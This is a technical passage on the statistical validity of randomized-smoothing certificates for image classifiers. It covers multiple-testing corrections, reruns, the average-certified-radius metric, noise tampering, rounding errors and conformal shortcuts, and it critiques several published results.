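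The false discovery rate is the expected share of false certificates among all those issued. Fischer and colleagues describe it as the expected number of errors, which is a different quantity. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For N outputs and a target rate α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/N, then certifies the k outputs with the smallest p-values. If nearly all outputs pass, this threshold is close to α, the threshold for a single test. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or suitably positively dependent. For arbitrary dependence, the thresholds are divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 14 for a million pixels.

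The next table compares these guarantees for a million pixels, with n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. The rows for the false discovery rate assume that 900,000 pixels pass.

| Guarantee | Votes required |
|---|---|
| No false certificate, with 99.9% probability (Bonferroni) | 98 |
| At most 1,000 false certificates, with 99.9% probability | 94 |
| At most 10,000 false certificates, with 99.9% probability | 93 |
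| False discovery rate of 0.1%, any dependence | 91 |
| False discovery rate of 0.1%, Benjamini-Hochberg | 89 |
| No correction | 89 |

With 900,000 certified pixels, a false discovery rate of 0.1% allows an average of 900 false certificates per image, without identifying which pixels they are. These errors are unlikely to be scattered at random, because neighbouring pixels tend to fail together, and 900 adjacent pixels could be a distant pedestrian. The rate is also an average over repeated runs, so a procedure could meet it by being right in 999 runs and wrong about every pixel in one. Fischer and colleagues regard this kind of control as outside certified robustness and did not pursue it.

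Recent papers that control a false discovery rate in segmentation concern a different error. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) limits the expected share of sound pixels among those marked as defective. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) does the same for pixels marked as tumour in images of polyps, using 500 labelled images to set the cut-off. Both limits are averages over new images that resemble the labelled ones, and they don't establish whether an attacker could change which pixels are marked.

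*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) gives a guarantee against perturbations and leaves far fewer pixels uncertified than smoothing does. But the guarantee assumes that perturbations are drawn uniformly at random from the allowed set, while an attacker picks the worst one. In an image with 6.3 million colour values, a random perturbation typically moves the input towards a given flat boundary by only about 1/2,500 of the perturbation's length. A pixel's label can therefore stay the same under nearly all random perturbations of a given size but change under a deliberate perturbation that is hundreds of times smaller.

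## What does a reported certified accuracy guarantee?

Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25. They ran CERTIFY on 500 images, and it returned the correct class with a radius of at least 0.5 for about 245 of them. They call this share the approximate certified accuracy, because some of the certificates may be false. The true certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier g labels correctly at every point within the radius, and nobody can compute it exactly.

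Setting α = 0.001 limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately, so the expected number of false certificates among 500 images can reach 0.5, and the chance of at least one can reach about 39%. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the expected number can reach 10.

These are worst cases. At a radius of 2σ, the theorem requires p_A to be at least 0.977. With 100,000 noisy copies, an image whose p_A is 0.001 too low is certified at 2σ in fewer than one run in a million. The chance of a false certificate comes close to α only for images just below the threshold. Most test sets probably have few of those, but nobody knows how many, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

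### From the observed share to a lower bound

In their Theorem 6, Cohen and colleagues turn the observed share into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy of the test set. Let m be the number of test images and Y the number that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at radius r. Call an image good if g labels it correctly everywhere within r, and bad otherwise, and write m_good and m_bad for the two totals. CERTIFY can miss a good image, which only lowers Y. It counts a bad image with probability at most α. If F is the number of bad images it counts, then

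m_good ≥ Y − F.

The expected value of F is at most αm_bad, and its variance is at most α(1 − α)m_bad. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded variables can exceed its expected value. With probability at least 1 − ρ, it gives

F ≤ αm_bad + √(2α(1 − α)m_bad ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

The rest is algebra. Replace m_bad by m − m_good in the first term and by the larger number m in the second, solve for m_good and divide by m:

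m_good/m ≥ (1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

Here ρ is a second failure probability, for the statement about the whole test set. With an observed share of 49%, m = 500 images and α = ρ = 0.001, the three subtracted terms are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.46 percentage points. Dividing by 1 − α adds back 0.05 points, so the bound is 48.0%. With 10,000 images, the three terms total 0.24 points and the bound is 48.8%.

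Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves for their 500 ImageNet images. The curves almost overlap, so they report uncorrected shares everywhere else.

Bernstein's inequality is somewhat loose for events this rare. The number of bad images that CERTIFY counts is stochastically no larger than a binomial count with m_bad trials and probability α. Inverting that binomial directly, as the Clopper-Pearson bound does for votes, raises the lower bound for 500 images from 48.0% to 48.4%, which is the reported accuracy minus three certificates.

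Theorem 6 covers one radius at a time, but papers usually show a whole curve. With probability above 99.9%, at most four of the 500 certificates are false, whatever their radii, so subtracting four images, or 0.8 percentage points, at every radius gives a lower bound for the entire curve.

All of these corrections assume that the noise is independent across images. If the evaluation code resets the random number generator to the same seed before every image, false certificates can occur together. The expected number of false certificates is still at most 0.5, but Bernstein's inequality and the binomial calculation no longer apply. A Bonferroni correction over the 500 images would still be valid.

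### The images outside the test set

Theorem 6 bounds the accuracy on the 500 images that were certified. Readers usually want to know how the classifier does on images in general, and α has no bearing on that error. If the 500 images were a random sample, the standard error of the observed 49% would be

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. This is about twice the correction from Theorem 6, and a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points in each direction.

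One lower bound can cover both errors. Let θ be the certified accuracy over all images, and q the probability that CERTIFY counts a randomly drawn image as correct and certified. Since CERTIFY counts a bad image with probability at most α, q is at most θ + α(1 − θ), and so

θ ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α).

A Clopper-Pearson lower bound on q, computed from 245 successes in 500 trials, then gives a lower bound on θ of about 45% at 95% confidence and about 42% at 99.9%. False certificates account for less than 0.1 points of the gap between the observed 49% and either bound, so a stricter α would barely raise the bounds. The rest of the gap comes from testing only 500 images.

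Certifying 10,000 ImageNet images would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points, but at 110 seconds per image it would take about 300 hours. To estimate accuracy at one moderate radius, it can be better to spread the same computation over more images. Certifying 5,000 images with 10,000 copies each takes as much computation as certifying 500 images with 100,000 copies each, but reduces the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.7. The smaller n lowers the certified accuracy slightly and makes it impossible to certify radii above 3.20σ.

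Cohen and colleagues chose their ImageNet subset by taking every hundredth image of the 50,000 in the validation set, not by random sampling. If the files are sorted by class, with 50 images per class, this picks one image from every second class and none from the others, so the standard error is only a rough guide.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise, because only the images that exactly one of them certifies affect the difference. If there are 25 such images out of 500, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point. Published differences are often smaller. For example, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) lists two ImageNet training methods at 37.8% and 37.6% for the same noise level and radius, a difference of one image in a test of 500.

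### Running CERTIFY again

CERTIFY's guarantee covers a single run. If an evaluator reruns it with fresh noise whenever it abstains, up to k runs in total, and reports the first certificate, the union bound guarantees only that the chance of a false certificate is at most kα. For an input on the boundary of a linear classifier, ten runs raise that chance from 0.1% to about 1%, and an evaluator who kept rerunning CERTIFY until it returned a certificate would need about 1,000 runs on average.

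The correction is to fix the number of attempts, k, before the first run and use level α/k for each attempt. If the first attempt uses α and a second is then added at α/2, the levels add up to 1.5α. Planning for more attempts reduces the radius only slightly. With 60,000 votes out of 100,000, planning for two attempts instead of one reduces it by less than 0.001σ. If there is no fixed limit on attempts, the j-th run can use level α/(j(j + 1)), as in the simplest confidence sequence.

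The same correction applies if the evaluator tries k seeds for an image and keeps the largest radius. Without it, trying ten seeds for each of 500 images allows up to five expected false certificates instead of 0.5. A single larger run is also a better use of computation, since one unanimous run of a million copies certifies 4.35σ, while ten unanimous runs of 100,000 copies, each at α/10, certify only 3.74σ. An evaluator who adds copies after seeing some votes needs a confidence sequence or another valid stopping rule.

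Choosing the one seed that gives the highest certified accuracy on the whole test set does less harm. If the evaluator applies Theorem 6 to each of the k seeds with ρ/k in place of ρ, all k bounds, including the one for the chosen seed, hold together with probability at least 1 − ρ. With ten seeds and 500 images, this correction lowers the bound from 48.0% to 47.7%. The guarantee for a single image still needs α/k in place of α, although one image has little influence on which seed is chosen.

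Rerunning certification is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the votes, such as a power failure. Reruns are hard to detect because a paper that reports the tenth attempt looks the same as one that reports the first.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

An evaluator might also certify each image at several noise levels and keep the largest radius. With k noise levels, this is k tests, so each needs level α/k. This correction accounts only for sampling error. The theorem also requires the same σ at the two points where it compares g, and an attacker's perturbation can change σ if the classifier chooses it separately for each input.

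Suppose inputs lie on a line, and f returns "dog" between 0.1 and 1.25 and "cat" everywhere else. The classifier computes a radius for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1, and returns the label with the larger radius.

| Input | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1 | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat, radius 0.10 | cat, radius 0.37 | cat |
| 0.35 | dog, radius 0.25 | cat, radius 0.22 | dog |

At 0, the combined classifier returns "cat" with a radius of 0.37, but moving the input by 0.35 changes its label. Each radius at 0 is correct for its own smoothed classifier, but the combined classifier is a different function, so neither certificate applies to it. The probabilities in the example are exact, so using more noisy copies would not fix the problem.

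Sun and colleagues note that early methods with a variable σ usually violated the theory in this way, and that later ones are sound. Without one of these later methods, a deployed classifier must use the same σ for every input.

A different and common practice is to choose one σ for the whole test set. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, since a user who cares about one radius would pick σ for that radius. Each point on the resulting curve is one classifier's certified accuracy, but no single classifier achieves the whole curve. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the 49% at radius 0.5 comes from σ = 0.25 and the 12% at radius 3 from σ = 1.

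With k noise levels, Theorem 6 must again be applied with ρ/k in place of ρ. Choosing the best σ on the test images also favours whichever σ happens to suit those images. If three noise levels were equally good and their errors were independent, the measured accuracy of the best one on 500 images would exceed its true accuracy by about 1.9 points. The bias is smaller when all three are tested on the same images, because their errors are then correlated. Choosing σ on separate images removes the bias.

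### Why average certified radius misleads

Many papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, counting each misclassification or abstention as zero. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. It depends on n because the largest radius that CERTIFY can return depends on n.

Suppose a tenth of the test images get unanimous votes with both 10,000 and 100,000 noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, using the larger sample raises the average radius by 0.03 from these images alone. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the average radii of the two best training methods at this noise level differ by 0.003. Average radii from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable, and neither are certified accuracies near the largest radius the smaller sample can certify.

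The sample size can change which classifier ranks first. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier ignores its input and always returns the same class, so it is wrong on half the data. The other is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9. The last row of the table is calculated from the radii for a unanimous vote and a 90% vote.

| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
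|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The order reverses twice between 50 and 200 copies. With more copies, the second classifier's average approaches 1.28, while the constant classifier's average grows without limit. Sun and colleagues prove that, in general, a constant classifier can reach any average radius if n is large enough.

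The average also rewards improvements on easy images far more than on hard ones. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising it from zero to 0.76. Near the ceiling for 100,000 copies, a small increase in p_A adds more than 1,000 times as much radius as the same increase just above one half. Below one half, it adds nothing. (The paper describes the slope near one half as close to zero, but just above one half it is about 2.5σ.)

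To test whether this has affected research, Sun and colleagues built a training method that favours easy images. It starts from ordinary training with Gaussian noise, then discards images with a low p_A, samples the remaining images more often if their estimated radius is larger, and searches for noise that makes the network misclassify them. The table compares this method on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with plain noise training and with CAT-RS, the 2023 method that previously had the highest average.

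| Training | Average radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The new method has the highest average radius and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. On ImageNet, it recovered 85% to 97% of the best specialised methods' improvement over plain noise training.

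Sun and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that existing methods raise the average certified radius only by focusing on easy images. CAT-RS certifies 50.5% of images at radius 0.5, which requires a p_A of only 0.84, while plain noise training certifies 45.7%. The gain therefore extends beyond images that f labels almost perfectly, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii. The existing methods do worse on images with p_A near or below one half, but this loss is not visible in the average radius.

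Their survey shows how heavily papers rely on the average radius. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that trained or modified a network and claimed the best results, eight reported the average radius, and seven of those eight did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues suggest instead reporting the distribution of p_A over the test images, estimated with a large n such as 100,000. One classifier is better than another at any sample size if, for every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it has at least as many images above that value. If the two distributions cross, which classifier is better depends on the radius, so no single number can rank them.

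### When the noise is not what the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise is different, sampling more copies only gives a more precise estimate of a probability that the theorem doesn't apply to. For example, suppose σ is supposed to be 0.5, but a coding error makes the noise's standard deviation 0.25. For the linear classifier and an input at distance 1 from the boundary, the class then has probability Φ(1/0.25) = Φ(4), and the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the true distance.

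Mistakes about units have a similar effect. Networks often standardise each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before this step, so their radii are in the original pixel units. If the noise is added afterwards, a radius of 1 is only about 0.2 in pixel units. They standardised first in some comparisons with other defences, and warn that those radii are not comparable with the others in the paper.

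An attacker could also tamper with the noise. Computers produce it with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows fixed rules. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered such a generator so that the noise deviated from a Gaussian distribution, then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The most effective alteration more than doubled the certified radius for 18% of the images on which the original and altered procedures predicted the same class. An overestimate of this size matters in practice, because even with untampered noise, Cohen and colleagues' attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded for 53% of images at twice the certified radius.

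The headline figure of Dahiya and colleagues is an 81-fold overestimate of one image's certified radius. Their largest possible radius with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25 is 0.80, so the true certified radius for that image can't have been larger than about 0.01. The share of images whose radius at least doubled is more informative than this one ratio.

Standard tests for random number generators can miss such tampering. The tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, check for properties that matter in cryptography, mainly unpredictable bits, whereas smoothing needs the final noise to have the right distribution. Dahiya and colleagues found that three of the NIST tests detected every altered generator when run on a million bits. But the recommended minimum for those tests is only 100 bits, and subtle changes went undetected in samples of up to about 100,000 bits. A test of the Gaussian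 noise itself, on 5,000 samples, missed one of the altered generators.

They recommend running several different tests directly on the Gaussian noise, with about 100,000 samples, and treating the random number generator as a component that has to be trusted. A second evaluator can also repeat the certification on another machine with an independent generator.

Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the binomial distribution also requires f's output on one noisy copy not to depend on earlier copies. A function that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards, their example, violates this condition. So does a network whose calculations for one image depend on the other images in the same batch.

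### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the result when they add noise to a pixel value. The rounded sum can reveal information about the original value, because some starting values cannot produce some sums. The smoothing theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of nearby images, but Voráček and Hein show that in high dimensions, two nearby images can have almost no rounded noisy copies in common.

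A classifier built to exploit this can get certificates that are badly wrong. In their one-dimensional example, CERTIFY's method with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.26 using Hoeffding's inequality and 1.9 using the Clopper-Pearson bound, but the smoothed classifier returns a different class at a distance of about 0.8. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they prove that a classifier can have 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images even though every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to fake robustness on a known test set, and compare this to the cars that detected emissions tests.

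These examples were constructed deliberately. Voráček and Hein also propose a procedure that remains sound under rounding and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. For images with discrete pixel values, it runs at essentially the same speed as the usual procedure. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the usual ones, which suggests that rounding rarely matters unless someone exploits it. They still recommend the sound version, because a lack of counterexamples doesn't prove that a classifier is safe.

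Rounding affects other kinds of certificates too. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) finds adversarial examples inside the certified radius of linear models, whose certificates are exact in theory, and of a network checked by a leading verification program. It proposes using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outward. This handles small errors in computing a radius, but it would not be enough for Voráček and Hein's example, where the radius formula is computed accurately from votes that come from the wrong distribution.

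### What a paper has to state

The most useful thing a paper can publish is the number of votes for the certified class on every image. With these counts, a reader can recompute the radii for another α or confidence bound, and would notice a mistake such as a missing one-sided correction.

Readers can also use the counts to test a certificate with fresh noise. A radius of 3.81σ requires p_A to be at least 0.999931, so 100,000 new noisy copies should produce at most about seven dissenting votes on average. Seventeen or more would be enough to reject that bound on p_A at the 99.9% confidence level. Rejecting it removes the basis for the certificate but does not prove that g is vulnerable within the radius.

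To let others check its certificates, a paper has to state:

- the weights of the base classifier, the preprocessing, σ, and the units in which it measures the radius;
- n₀, n, α and the confidence bound, including whether it used separate copies to choose the class and how it bounded p_B;
- the rule for stopping, if the number of copies varied;
- which test images it used, how it selected them, and whether abstentions count as errors;
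- the number of runs, seeds and noise levels tried, including those left out of the results;
- whether its confidence level applies to one image, to the accuracy at one radius or to the whole curve, with the value of ρ if it corrected the accuracy;
- the vote counts and predicted class for each image;
- the random number generator, the seed, the software versions and the numerical precision.

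## Can a cheaper estimate replace sampling at each input?

Even with early stopping, certifying one input takes hundreds or thousands of runs of f. Some methods avoid most of these runs by predicting the top-class probability, or the certificate itself, from one or a few runs. Most of these methods change the guarantee.

CERTIFY's guarantee holds for each input separately, because only the noise is random. A marginal guarantee treats the input as random too. It limits the average error over inputs from the same source as a calibration set (the examples used to adjust the method), so the method can still fail every time on some inputs. Without fresh noise, it repeats the same mistake on the same input, and an attacker who finds such an input can keep using it.

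### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns predictions of unknown quality into bounds with a marginal guarantee. Suppose a second network outputs q, an estimate of p_A, from one forward pass on an input.

1. Collect M inputs that played no part in training and come from the same source as future inputs.
2. For each one, compute q and a trusted value p, and record the excess q − p.
3. Choose γ, the share of failures to allow. Sort the excesses from smallest to largest and let δ be the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up.
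4. For a new input, use q − δ as the lower bound on p_A.

Take nine calibration images with excesses −0.03, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, and let γ = 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so δ is the eighth smallest excess, 0.08. A new image with q = 0.93 gets the bound 0.93 − 0.08 = 0.85 and a radius of 1.04σ. If all ten images come from the same source, the new image's excess is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It exceeds 0.08 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has probability 0.2.

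This argument holds however good or bad the network is, but a bad network has large excesses, which make δ large and the radii small. The inputs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With γ = 0.001, there must also be at least 999 calibration inputs, because otherwise the position exceeds M.

The guarantee can hold even when the bound is wrong for every input in a group. Suppose the network overestimates p_A by 0.3 on night scenes, which make up 8% of images, and by at most 0.05 on the rest. With γ = 0.1 and a large calibration set, δ is at most 0.05. A night scene with p_A = 0.65 then has q = 0.95 and a bound of at least 0.90, so it gets a radius of at least 1.28σ, while the theorem supports only 0.39σ. Every night scene gets a radius that is too large, but the average failure rate is still below 10%.

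### Predicting the vote with a second network

*RRISE* follows this recipe. It starts from a copy of f and retrains the last layer to predict, from the clean image, how f's votes on noisy copies would split between the classes. The training targets come from running f on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. For calibration, the trusted value p is a Clopper-Pearson lower bound, with failure probability β, on the probability of the new network's predicted class.

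With probability at least 1 − β − γ over the calibration images, the noise and the new image, q − δ is at most p_A. This guarantee accounts for both the network's prediction error and the sampling error at calibration. The M Clopper-Pearson bounds don't need a correction for M claims, because the proof relies only on a hypothetical bound of the same kind for the new image. That image's excess, noise included, is exchangeable with the calibration images' excesses, so γ covers the comparison between them and β has to cover only the hypothetical bound.

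In the main experiments β + γ is 0.25, which is 250 times the usual α. The sampling baseline also uses α = 0.25, but the two values aren't equivalent, because a failed Clopper-Pearson bound is usually only slightly too high, while a failed conformal bound can be too high by any amount.

A corollary states that if q − δ exceeds 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − β − γ the predicted class is g's class and g predicts that class throughout the radius. The proposition limits failures as a share of all images, not of the images that receive certificates. If 70% of images receive a certificate and failures occur on 25% of all images, up to 36% of the certificates could be unsupported.

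Stricter levels require much larger offsets. Since q is at most 1, the bound is at most 1 − δ, which caps the radius. The next table gives the average offset that *RRISE* reports for each level and the largest radius that offset allows.

| β + γ | δ, CIFAR-10 | Largest radius | δ, CIFAR-100 | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 2.05σ | 0.16 | 0.99σ |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.08σ | 0.44 | 0.15σ |
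| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.77σ | 0.57 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.25σ | 0.76 | none |

For comparison, 10,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001 certify 3.20σ.

The reported certified accuracy doesn't reflect these limits. At radius 0, *RRISE* lists 70.3% for CIFAR-10, against 70.9% with 10,000 copies per image, and 33.9% for CIFAR-100, against 34.8%. But the CIFAR-100 figure is the same at all four levels, including the two where no image can be certified, so the column seems to leave out the offset. The same problem affects the comparison with an earlier network of this kind, which had no calibration of its own. On CIFAR-100, that network's offset is 0.98 even at the loosest level, which rules out every certificate, yet the table lists its certified accuracy as 17.8%. The claim that *RRISE* reaches 1.91 times the earlier network's certified accuracy comes from dividing 33.9% by 17.8%.

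After training, each image takes one run of the new network. Preparing the targets for CIFAR-10 takes 50,000 × 10,000 = 500 million runs of f, so the method breaks even after about 50,000 images if the alternative is 10,000 copies per image. Against two adaptive sampling methods, *RRISE* gives break-even points of about 211,000 and 181,000 images. These match looser settings of the two methods, which used 2,373 and 2,758 copies per image. The 5,883 and 7,281 copies per image that the paper lists for them imply break-even points of about 85,000 and 69,000 images.

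More seriously, the conformal guarantee, unlike CERTIFY's, doesn't cover attacked images, because it holds only for images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. The new network runs on the image without noise, so an attacker may be able to find a small change that makes the network confident in a wrong class. *RRISE* names distribution shift as a limitation and suggests monitoring and recalibration, but neither stops an attacker from altering a single image.

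### Approving certificates with one noisy copy

Zargarbashi and colleagues design their marginal guarantee for attacked inputs. They assume the clean image comes from the same source as the calibration images and an attacker may then move it by up to r. Their method calibrates a proxy, a test that takes little compute. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs f, and accepts the input if the score for the label exceeds a threshold λ. Otherwise, it rejects the input.

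A false approval occurs when an attack changes the label and the proxy still approves. For every attack within r, the probability of a false approval is guaranteed to be at most α, averaged over clean images, calibration sets and noise. The default α is 0.05.

To calibrate, one runs CERTIFY at radius r on n clean images. The images that it certifies can't lead to false approvals, because no attack within r changes their label. For the others, one adds noise once and counts how many the proxy would approve. If k is that count, the procedure picks the smallest λ for which

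(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

The added 1 counts the new image as if it were a false approval. The right-hand side is below α because an attack can make approval more likely. Approval of a noisy copy is a yes-or-no event, like a vote, so an approval probability of p at the clean image can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) after the attack. This function is concave in p, so its average over images is at most its value at the average p. Keeping the average approval probability below the right-hand side for clean images therefore keeps it below α for attacked ones.

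The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. The second and third columns follow from the formula with α = 0.05 and n = 500, the size of the largest calibration set in the experiments.

| Radius | Level for clean images | Largest k | Certified by sampling | Approved by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 24 | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 12 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 7 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
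| 0.5 | 0.41% | 1 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | none | 45.5% | none |

At radius 0.75, even k = 0 fails the condition, and meeting it would take about 1,200 calibration images.

At radius 0.14, the proxy approved 2.3% of images that sampling had not certified. Not all of these are false approvals, since sampling also fails to certify some robust images. The guarantee again limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, so at radius 0.5, where the proxy approves 29% of inputs, an attacker could in principle make up to 5 of every 29 approvals false. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the false approval rate can exceed α for a single class or region of inputs.

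Deciding whether to approve an image takes one run with the proxy instead of 1,950, but the label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. Another option is to run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14, this takes 829 runs on average and approves 72.4% of images, which is the 70.1% that sampling approves plus the 2.3% that only the proxy approves. Calibration with 500 images takes about a million runs, 500 times fewer than computing the training targets for *RRISE*.

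Because of sampling error, CERTIFY may wrongly certify up to 0.1% of the calibration images, which raises the limit only from 5% to 5.1%. The 50-copy vote weakens the guarantee more. The proof assumes that a certified image keeps its label under attack, which is true of g, but a vote over 50 copies can be wrong near the edge of the certified radius. The limit of α therefore applies to g's label and doesn't include errors in the vote.

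A version that spends more computation on calibration reaches larger radii. It estimates each calibration image's approval probability from up to 20,000 noisy copies and computes an upper Clopper-Pearson bound for each image at level ε/n, so that all n bounds hold with probability at least 1 − ε. It also lowers the target from α to α − ε. It selects λ with one batch of noise and tests it with another, because searching for the best λ on the same copies would bias the bounds. CERTIFY needs fresh copies after its guess for the same reason. If the test fails, the proxy approves nothing, and trying again with fresh noise would require splitting ε between the attempts. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, this version approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75. At the same radius, sampling certified 59.8%, and the version with less computation for calibration approved none.

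### Replacing the noise with a formula

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, estimate the vote analytically. Their method works on a network that nobody has trained on noisy images:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its internal features would change under small changes to the pixels.
2. Treat that relationship as linear, and add some uncertainty about the last layer's weights. The noise then gives the class scores an approximately normal distribution with a known mean and covariance.
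3. Use a formula called the Laplace bridge to convert it into a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of class probabilities that sum to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 sets from the Dirichlet distribution, and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
5. Apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to this count, and compute the radius as usual.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution is much faster than running a network. Lin and colleagues report 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, one network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

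The confidence level covers only step 4. More draws bring the bound closer to the Dirichlet distribution's probability, but that probability can be far from p_A, and the bound doesn't account for the difference. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error from step 3 in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The limit contains a constant that they don't evaluate, and it applies when the class scores vary little under the noise. It doesn't cover the linear approximation in step 2.

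Even a small known divergence would reduce the certified radius. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 means any probability could be off by up to 0.07. An estimate of 0.99 would then guarantee a probability of only 0.92, and the radius would fall from 2.33σ to 1.40σ.

The experiments suggest that the actual error is much larger. The table shows certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 draws or noisy copies.

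| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no noise training | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Sampling, noise training | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Laplace bridge, no noise training | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

The last row, which Lin and colleagues present as an improvement in certified accuracy, could not come from a better estimate of the same p_A. With 100,000 copies, sampling underestimates p_A by about half a percentage point at most, so it would certify nearly every image whose p_A supports the radius. At radius 0.5, p_A has to be at least 0.84. If the first and last rows refer to the same kind of network, as the descriptions indicate, the formula gives a p_A of at least 0.84 for about 80% of images where sampling finds it to be lower. The theorem does not support those certificates.

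An unreliable estimate can still save computation if it is used only to choose CERTIFY's guess of the top class or a suitable sample size, because the bound then comes from fresh noisy copies of the input.

### Reusing samples from an earlier model

Incremental certification requires fewer runs of the network while keeping the guarantee for each input. Developers often modify a network after certifying it, for example by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024) reuse the original network's votes to certify the modified one.

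Let f′ be the modified network, and let ζ be the probability that f and f′ return different classes on a noisy copy. Whenever f returns the top class and the two agree, f′ returns it too, so f′ returns it with probability at least p_A − ζ. If L is a lower bound on p_A and U an upper bound on ζ, the certified radius for the modified network is

σΦ⁻¹(L − U).

By the union bound, the two failure probabilities must add up to at most α, and both bounds can use the same noisy copies. One can therefore store the random seeds and f's outputs, and run only f′ on some of the old copies.

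Suppose f gave the top class 90,000 of 100,000 votes, and f′ disagrees with f on one of 1,000 copies. With an error probability of 0.0005 for each bound, L = 0.8969 and U = 0.0100, and the radius is 1.21σ. Certifying f′ from scratch with 1,000 copies and the same vote share would give 1.11σ. The radius is larger with the first method because disagreements are rare, so 1,000 copies bound their probability tightly, while a 90% vote share varies a lot from sample to sample. At a 99% share the two radii are 2.03σ and 1.98σ, so the gain is small. The method only helps with inputs already certified for the original network.

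### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction usually returns a set of labels instead of a bound on a probability. Each possible label y gets a score between 0 and 1 that is low if y fits the input, such as 1 minus the network's probability for y. The set contains every label whose score is at most a threshold τ, which comes from the true labels' scores on calibration images. It includes the true label for, say, 90% of new images on average. An attacker can remove the true label from the set by raising its score above τ.

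*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing to prevent this. If S is the average score over noisy copies of the clean image, an attack of size r can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) + r/σ). Raising the threshold τ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + r/σ) therefore keeps the true label in the set. For r = σ/2, a threshold of 0.6 becomes 0.77.

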